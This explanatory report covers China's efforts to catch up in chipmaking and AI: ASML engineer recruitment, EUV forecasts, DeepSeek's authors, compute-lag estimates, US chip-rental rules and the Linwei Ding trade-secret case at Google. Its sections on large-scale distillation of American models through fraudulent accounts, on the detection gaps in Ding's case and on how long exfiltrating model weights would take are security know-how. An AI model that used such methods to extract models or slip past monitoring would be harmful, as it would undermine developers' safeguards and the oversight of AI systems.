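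Unlike the Germans whom the Soviet Union kept away from its most secret work, the ASML veterans were returning to their native country, so China could put them at the center of a secret project and have them train the graduates.

### Why ASML could not stop them

ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has trouble enforcing them abroad, and European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, kept working in Beijing with government support. ASML told Reuters that it could not control where former employees worked.

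Even a perfectly enforced confidentiality agreement would not erase what an engineer has learned about solving problems. A court can identify a copied drawing, but it would struggle to establish that an engineer abandoned a bad design early because they had seen it fail at ASML. American law restricts what US citizens may do for advanced Chinese chip factories, but most of ASML's engineers are not American.

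In December 2025 the Dutch defense ministry said it was developing rules that would require "knowledge institutions" (usually universities and research institutes) to screen staff who could reach sensitive technology, in order to exclude people with bad intentions or at risk of coming under pressure. Such screening might catch a spy, but it would do little to stop an engineer who worked loyally for 20 years, retired and then accepted a large bonus, and better vetting might not have stopped Khan either.

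ASML gives only selected employees access to EUV information. This restriction is probably more useful than screening, because it limits what any one person can take and does not require predicting what they will do after they retire.

### What the engineers could and could not carry

The recruits could explain how the whole machine works, including how the laser, the tin and the mirrors affect one another. For example, tin debris dirties the mirror that collects the light, so a change that produces more power can also ruin the mirror sooner. The recruits also knew which approaches had failed. ASML tried xenon as the source of its plasma before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Much of this history is in published research, but a veteran can explain which published ideas proved useful in practice.

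In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, asked seven industry experts what China most needed to make chipmaking equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as the combination of investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection, according to the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast by Low and colleagues. The panel was small, but its answer fits what the Shenzhen sources said.

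ASML's engineers, however, do not know how to make every part of the machine. The German company Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which take months to produce. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes them works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. Another German company, Trumpf, is the only supplier of the main laser, which weighs more than 17 tons, according to TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the light source.

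China would therefore have to recruit from several companies to get all the necessary skills, and would still need the specialized factories in which to use them. Sources on the Shenzhen project said the machine lagged behind ASML's largely because the team could not get optics like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun supplied optics that got the prototype working but still needed a lot of improvement.

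Khan's knowledge of suppliers helped Pakistan because many of them were willing to sell. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, so knowing who they are helps China much less. That knowledge is mainly useful for finding used parts, which may be enough for one prototype but not for a production line.

### Liang Mong-song and SMIC

Recruits can achieve much more when the new employer already has the machines. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined its South Korean rival, Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already mass-producing 14-nanometer chips, so the order came too late to protect much of TSMC's lead.

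In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The AI Futures Project credits him and the engineers he brought with making it a global competitor. It reports that he raised the yield of SMIC's 14-nanometer process, the share of chips that worked, from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year. This was very fast, but yields on a new process usually start low and improve, so Liang does not deserve credit for the whole increase.

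SMIC could buy immersion DUV machines from ASML, but it lacked people who knew how to get good results from them. An experienced team could supply that knowledge within months. SMIC later reached 7 nanometers with the same type of machine. It has also tried to make 5-nanometer chips but has apparently not achieved a viable yield. Its lack of EUV machines is probably a large part of the reason, since its managers and engineers had already shown they could master a new process.

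### Progress in 2026

In October 2026, the Shanghai company Langdao Silex displayed a prototype EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company, founded in 2024, to a laboratory at Tsinghua University. Its staff said that 90 percent of the system was Chinese-made and that mass production was three to five years away. The company's product page lists the source's power as more than 15 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour in 2018, and it demonstrated 1,000 watts in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026).

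These figures are not directly comparable, because Langdao Silex does not state where in the system it measured the power. The 15 watts may not be China's best result, since Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of about 100 watts from a different design in Harbin. A factory would need far more than 15 watts, and the light source is only one part of the machine.

TMTPost attributes the company's quick progress to Chinese suppliers who could already provide mirrors and vacuum equipment, rather than to any exceptional individual. The article is enthusiastic about Chinese industry, but its explanation is plausible. It also suggests that China is getting better at using recruits' knowledge, since ASML veterans can now work with local companies that understand what they need.

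Experts quoted in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. That motive explains the Shenzhen prototype less easily, because its developers went to great lengths to hide it.

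China has got further with DUV. According to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a state-owned company called Aishengna began producing immersion machines in July 2026 and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Her source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's output of 130 a year. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so even 20 a year would be less than half of what it was importing.

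### When China might catch up

Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines might be in large-scale commercial use. In their first method, they took the year China started and added the time the global industry had needed to go from early development to mass production. In their second, they matched China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine and assumed that the remaining development would take China as long as it had taken ASML. For EUV, they judged the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers began making 5-nanometer chips in 2020, 12 to 14 years later.

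| Chinese machine | Method | Years needed in the past | Counted from | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | Whole industry | 27 to 30 | 2011 or 2002 | 2032 to 2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | Matching machine | 8 to 11 | 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | Whole industry | 23 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | Matching machine | 12 to 14 | 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

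The forecasters recommend starting from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then adjusting for differences between China's situation and ASML's. The latest EUV date, 2044, looks too late even by their own evidence. It assumes that China began in 2021 and progresses at the industry's old pace, so that in 2025 it would have been where the industry was in 2001. But the forecasters judged the prototype to be at the industry's 2006 level or later.

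The same comparison roughly shows how much the recruits and salvaged parts helped. The industry took nine to eleven years from 1997 to reach that level. China took only four if its serious work began in 2021, but ten if it began in 2015, when the government made EUV a national goal. In the second case, the help saved almost no time. The prototype also contained foreign parts that China cannot make, so matching it to ASML's early machines probably overstates China's progress.

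China could progress faster than forecast. It knows that EUV works, can hire people who know which approaches failed, and can steal documents by hacking. The state can pay suppliers who have no commercial reason to invest, and its main chip fund plans to spend $48 billion in its current phase. Chinese researchers are also exploring particle accelerators as a light source, which might avoid some of ASML's problems, though this work is still early.

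AI could make an even larger difference. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can help write, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. ASML had no comparable tools when it developed the technology. Engineers would still have to make and test real mirrors, so AI is unlikely to speed up every part of the work equally. The AI Futures Project calls how much AI would help a large source of uncertainty.

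Other differences could make China slower than ASML. ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders when they began working on EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university research, and one missing component can hold up the whole machine. China also makes less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals it uses in certain DUV machines, and has barely begun research on those for EUV.

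Other forecasts seem much more optimistic about China. In March 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted that China would have fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. But ASML's own EUV machines could be described as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and Low and colleagues could be right about the late 2030s. The Shenzhen project could make a few working chips by 2030 without giving China a useful supply. The later date matters more for AI, because a developer needs very large numbers of chips.

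ASML also needed demanding customers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company and spent years testing its machines on real wafers. Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better, and ASML can still sell them some DUV models. Tighter export controls would slow the expansion of China's chip factories but would also give those factories a stronger reason to test Chinese machines and help improve them.

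## Chinese AI labs under chip controls

China probably won't have its own EUV machines in large-scale use before the late 2030s, so its AI companies have a limited supply of advanced chips. They still release models that come close to the best American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, drew the world's attention to this with its R1 model in January 2025. If skilled researchers can make up for missing chips, chip export controls will achieve less than US officials hope, and it matters where those researchers learned their skills.

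### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek publishes its methods in papers that name many of its staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses the author lists of the first five papers to trace where these people had worked. The researchers looked up each author in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research that records authors' institutions over time. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published their update, which added two papers.

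| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55.2 percent) | 145 (53.5 percent) |
| Affiliated with a US institution at some point | 49 | 80 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Most of the others had been away only briefly. Of the 49 with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce leading AI researchers who never pass through the United States.

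That conclusion is probably right, but foreign experience is more common among DeepSeek's core researchers. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. The share of authors with American experience also rose between the two editions, from 24 percent to about 30 percent. DeepSeek looks a bit like the bomb programs that Carrigan studied, which also sent some of their staff abroad to train.

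The studies are much less informative about whether Chinese researchers in the United States tend to go home. According to the update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But the sample consists of people named on a Chinese company's papers, so naturally most of them are in China. A Chinese graduate who took a job at Google and stayed there would not appear in it. To measure how many people leave, a study would have to start with Chinese researchers in the United States and follow them. The update also reports that people who had stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to return, but only 13 authors had spent at least five years there.

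### Problems with author lists

Some of the people DeepSeek lists as authors on its papers are not researchers. The paper on V3, the model underlying R1, has 197 authors, including 30 who labeled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

The update also leaves 85 of the 356 authors, or 24 percent, out of its analysis because it has no affiliations for them, compared with 10 percent in the first study. The share who never left China would be 65 percent if all 85 had spent their careers there and 41 percent if none had. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent, because the authors without affiliations in the first study had published very little and were probably junior.

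Some of the recorded careers look wrong. The first study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer center in Houston, where DeepSeek engineers are unlikely to have worked. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other people who have the same name. That would make the authors look more international and more accomplished than they are. The share who never left China would then be even higher than recorded, but the finding that those with American experience are the most cited would be weaker.

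Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than news reports suggested. They point out that the 31 people named on all five early papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for everyone named on OpenAI's report on its o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full list. The median for DeepSeek's full list was 249, so the comparison doesn't show that its staff as a whole had stronger records than OpenAI's.

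### Papers, open models and job moves

Researchers who never leave China can still learn from the rest of the world because a lot of AI knowledge is public. DeepSeek built V3 as a mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only some of its parts on any given piece of text. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion adjustable numbers at a time, which saves a great deal of computing. The basic idea was already in the research literature. DeepSeek improved on it and published the results, so American companies can use the improvements too.

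Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability even more directly. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models based on Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from China's Alibaba. DeepSeek did not need anyone from Meta to explain how Llama worked, because it could train the finished model further.

Recruits from American AI companies seem to have mattered less to DeepSeek than recruits from ASML did to the Shenzhen project. The American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's list are mostly universities. Google and Intel appear, with one author each, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not. Corporate researchers often do not publish, so OpenAlex could have missed a few.

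### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, without hiring anyone or seeing the weights. Its developers send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distill American models against the owners' terms of use.

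On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning about distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. American companies had already made similar complaints. In February, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

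The scale of the distillation is large for a misuse of customer accounts but small compared with the data needed to train a model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens from American models would have been less than 1 percent of the total. Distilled answers are mainly useful in the second stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. They can replace a lot of expensive research and human-written examples at that stage, but developers still need chips for the first stage.

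The release dates also limit what distillation can explain. SecureWorld says that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, but most of the American models it lists came out after V3 and R1, so those models could only have helped with later versions. The agencies say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and developers were already using Kimi K3 by August, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last part of K3's development.

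The American government has been somewhat inconsistent about how well distillation works. In an April 2026 memo, the White House said distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If that is right, distillation may make Chinese models look closer to the frontier on standard tests than they are in practice. Distillation also leaves a company dependent on its rival's next model, much as East Germany came to depend on stolen technology.

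The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies also suggested that American companies should secretly give worse answers to suspicious accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that innocent customers would sometimes get the worse answers and have no way of knowing.

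In the warning, the agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the computing actually cost closer to half a billion dollars, which would mean that DeepSeek needed far more chips than the reported figure suggested.

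### How better methods make up for missing chips

A simple way to describe how better methods make up for missing compute is to multiply the two together:

effective compute = operations used in training × efficiency of the methods

Epoch AI estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. It rates models from different years on one scale of capability, compares their scores with the compute used to train them, and works out statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

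Suppose two labs have equally good methods, but one has ten times as much compute as the other, and neither amount changes. The smaller lab will match the larger lab's current model once methods have become ten times as efficient. If this takes t years:

6^t = 10

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

So a lab with a tenth of the compute would be about 15 months behind. This is a long time in AI, but much shorter than the delays that a lack of fissile material caused in bomb programs.

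### Why the simple sum misleads

The lag depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which researchers dispute. If methods improve only threefold a year, as Mertens and colleagues found for techniques shared across the industry, the lag rises to 2.1 years. Kaplan claims that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If he is right, methods have improved faster than the estimates suggest, and the lag is shorter.

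The example also holds compute constant, although AI companies keep buying chips. If both labs double their compute every year and the smaller one stays at a tenth, each lab's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The lag then falls to ln 10 / ln 12, or about 11 months, because the smaller lab's faster growth brings it to the larger lab's current level sooner.

Assuming that the smaller lab has current methods is also generous, because American companies keep many techniques secret. If the smaller lab's methods are six months old, the lag in the original example grows by six months, to about 1.8 years. A lab that is short of chips will also find it harder to develop methods of its own.

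Some methods work better on large training runs than on small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. The difference in benefit would be much smaller between runs that differ tenfold in compute. But if many methods work this way, a lab with fewer chips will benefit less from a published technique than a lab with more.

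A company uses only part of its compute to train any one model, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. A Chinese lab with a tenth of an American rival's chips could use a larger share of them to train its main model, and distillation could reduce how much it has to experiment. It might then release a model only a few months behind its rival's, but it would find it harder to serve as many users.

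### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index combining several tests and, for each open-weight model, found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed.

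Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on tests of hacking skill. Inverting the formula above gives the difference in compute that would produce each lag if both sides had the same methods and those methods improved sixfold a year.

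| Measure | Lag | Compute gap that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 1.4 times |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 days | 1.6 times |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months | 1.9 times |
| Barry, hacking skill | 6 to 7 months | 2.4 to 2.8 times |

These gaps look much smaller than one would expect, given how few advanced chips China can make or buy. The measured lags may understate the real ones because, as Raschka points out, American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against judging every generation of models by the same benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed.

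But the lags would still be short even if they were twice as long as estimated. Distillation and good Chinese researchers are probably part of the reason. Chinese companies may also have had much more compute than estimates of China's domestic supply suggest, because they can rent chips abroad.

The comparison with American open-weight models also shows that a Chinese model's lag depends on more than export controls. Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have made Ergo a priority, however.

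### Could China train a frontier model on its own chips?

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which gave critics of chip controls a strong argument. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute. If a frontier model needs so little compute, more groups can afford to train one, and fewer of the necessary data centers will be large enough to attract attention. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the models, and that the strongest ones had probably used more.

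Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in an efficient training run, so the whole site could do 10^26 operations in roughly five weeks, or ten weeks if Huawei's chips were half as efficient in practice. So China apparently has enough domestic chips in one place to train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, if its engineers can get the chips to work well together.

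Estimates in H100 equivalents compare the maximum speed of chips, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes is an incomplete measure. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* is more optimistic and says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that claim is technically plausible.

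One successful training run would not make China equal to the United States in AI. Epoch AI has estimated that the Horinger site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

China can't easily make up for the chip controls with domestic production. Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's chips do more computing for each unit of memory, and this advantage should grow from almost three times to nine times, partly because export controls on lithography machines keep Huawei on older manufacturing processes. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Huawei will produce about 0.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028.

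A change in American policy could make a large difference to China's supply of AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Council was arguing against such sales, but its basic point fits Epoch AI's figures. Skilled researchers could not have made up for a shortage of that size by working harder, but they could look for chips elsewhere.

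### The rule on renting chips abroad

Under US export controls, Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but until recently they could rent them in data centers outside China. The US Commerce Department moved to close this large gap in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

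The reported effects suggest how much Chinese companies relied on overseas computing. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prioritizes foreign providers, and that its next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new restrictions could delay it into 2027.

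Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year would raise its models' average lag from five months to eight, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release. With six months between releases, a model's lag grows from two months to about eight by the time its successor arrives. With a year between releases, it would reach 14 months. The eight-month average is close to the forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

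These are forecasts from unnamed people close to the companies, made within days of the rule taking effect. The companies have reasons to exaggerate, since a chip shortage gives them an excuse for a late model and an argument for help from Beijing. GLM-5.5 was probably already late for other reasons, because a model due in November would have been nearly finished when the rule took effect. However, Moonshot had been paying for foreign chips long before anyone asked it about the rule, and it would have had little reason to do so if its researchers could have managed just as well with what was available in China. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January Chinese technology leaders had also played down hopes of overtaking the United States.

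Moonshot's dependence on rented chips also makes it harder to judge export controls by the lab's short lag. Critics can cite Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only two or three months behind the frontier, as evidence that the controls failed. But if Moonshot trained its models largely on American-designed chips in foreign data centers, the model shows what a capable Chinese lab can do when the controls leave it a way around them, not what it could do with Chinese chips alone.

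The November rule may be a better test, but the result will be hard to interpret. American companies are also making distillation harder, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two as a combined threat to Chinese developers. If Kimi K4 is late, Moonshot may have lacked chips, answers from American models to train on, or both. If it arrives on time, Moonshot may have found a way around the rule, or its researchers may have needed fewer foreign chips than the company thought.

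## The Linwei Ding case and insider theft at AI companies

Chinese developers can learn a lot from an American model by asking it questions, but not how its owner trained it or built the data center it runs on. An insider, someone who takes, leaks or misuses what they are authorized to access, could tell them. The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the judge overturned that part of the verdict seven months later.

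### What Ding copied

Ding worked on software that helps large numbers of chips run efficiently in Google's data centers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on May 21, 2022, and continued for almost a year. He pasted the contents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

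Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions "more than two thousand pages," presumably because it counts only the pages that contained trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips (TPUs), its systems for connecting thousands of chips, and the software that turns them into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

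About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing startup called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent nearly five months in China starting in October 2022 and met investors for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

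Ding was less discreet with investors, telling them he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. At Zhisuan, he also circulated a document about Google's platform that contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

The two sides disagreed about whether the files would have helped him do that. A defense expert told the jury that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the files and that they had minimal value to competitors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors called an MIT computer scientist to argue the opposite. The TPU designs would probably have been little use to a small startup, which had no advanced chip factory and would have struggled to find one willing to make the chips. The software documents suited Zhisuan's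 business much better, and Ding had the experience to interpret them. But he does not seem to have got very far. His lawyer told the jury that for months he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

### How Google found out

Google logged file transfers and restricted the most sensitive documents to employees whose jobs related to them. It also had automatic alerts for employees who seemed to badge into a building in one place while logging in from another. Even so, it took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads.

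On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Evidence at trial showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and therefore after he signed the statement.

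Ding had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference there in November. The company locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the old uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight, and arrested him two months later.

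Google's logs already contained the evidence, but nobody looked for it until news of the conference made Ding a suspect. If Google had searched his full history on December 8 instead of accepting a signed statement, it could have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner, perhaps before he downloaded them.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

Under US law, stealing a trade secret is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison for each count, compared with 10 for ordinary theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors first charged Ding only with theft and added seven counts of economic espionage in February 2025.

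Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the new counts before trial. He ruled that the law did not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. But he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360.

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. To show that he meant to help the Chinese government, prosecutors relied on his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. They also had evidence that he hoped to work with two state-controlled entities. But Ding's dealings with the state dated from September to December 2023, and he had finished copying the files that spring. Judge Chhabria thought it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's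 intent in the spring from what he did in November (Courthouse News).

Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned from the start to succeed by partnering with the government. They also argued that his December 2023 download was part of the same crime, and by then he did have dealings with the state. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

On August 20, 2026, the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage and upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government." There was no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google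 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The ruling seems right on this evidence. Many technology companies hope to sell to their government, and if that hope were enough, almost any theft for a Chinese startup would count as espionage. But the ruling doesn't show that a state link is impossible to prove. Ding's own lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the timing problem "with a few sentences" to the jury about the December download.

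The legal test fits some historical cases badly. Khan may have decided to help Pakistan only after he had access to centrifuge secrets. An employee who takes files to advance their career and finds a government buyer a year later can do as much damage as a recruited spy, but espionage would be harder to prove.

Intent to help a government usually shows up in messages, payments or a documented relationship, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. In an earlier Justice Department case over designs from the American chip companies Avago and Skyworks, a judge convicted the engineer Hao Zhang, who had worked with a Chinese state university, of economic espionage. But an obvious state link can create a different problem, as when prosecutors charged companies in the state-owned Pangang Group with economic espionage and the companies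 spent years disputing whether they had properly received a summons. The government eventually dropped the 15-year-old case, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

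This was a light sentence compared with that of Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. The files included technology for detecting missile launches that the company had developed for the US government, so the court had an obvious reason to treat his case as more serious. Still, a year in prison may not deter someone who expects to get rich from stolen files.

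In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the startup incubator that had agreed to invest in it. The sanctions stop Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, but do not freeze their assets (VOA Chinese, 2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department did not have to show that Ding meant to help Beijing.

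The sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, because an investment firm may want American money for its other startups. They also give Chinese investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But an incubator can back a company without knowing that its founder stole technology, and prosecutors charged only Ding.

### What an AI insider could carry

Model weights are the most valuable thing an insider could take, but they are also easier to guard than most secrets, since the file is huge and few employees need their own copy. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion adjustable numbers. If each takes up one byte, the file is about 671 gigabytes. Suppose a company limits data leaving its secure systems to one megabyte per second:

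671,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 671,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 days

Security staff have a good chance of noticing a transfer that lasts a week. But the weights also have to be on the machines that serve customers, and the engineers who maintain those machines may be able to get around the limits that slow transfers.

Stolen weights lose much of their value within months. By the estimates in the previous section, the best open-weight models are roughly two to seven months behind the best proprietary ones, so a thief who waited that long could download something similar for free. A hostile government could still do serious harm in those months, especially with a model good at hacking, and it could use the weights as a starting point for further training.

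Source code is much smaller than model weights, and many engineers need it every day, so it is harder to lock away without slowing their work. But it is less useful on its own, because training code often depends on a company's other software and particular hardware. Files like Ding's probably stay useful longer than weights, since companies use each generation of chips for several years.

The full training data is too large to steal easily. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would be about 60 terabytes if a token averages four bytes, and anyone can collect much of that kind of text from the public internet. The examples and tasks that experts write for the later stages of training are a more attractive target. They are expensive to produce and small enough to copy, and a rival could use them to train several generations of models.

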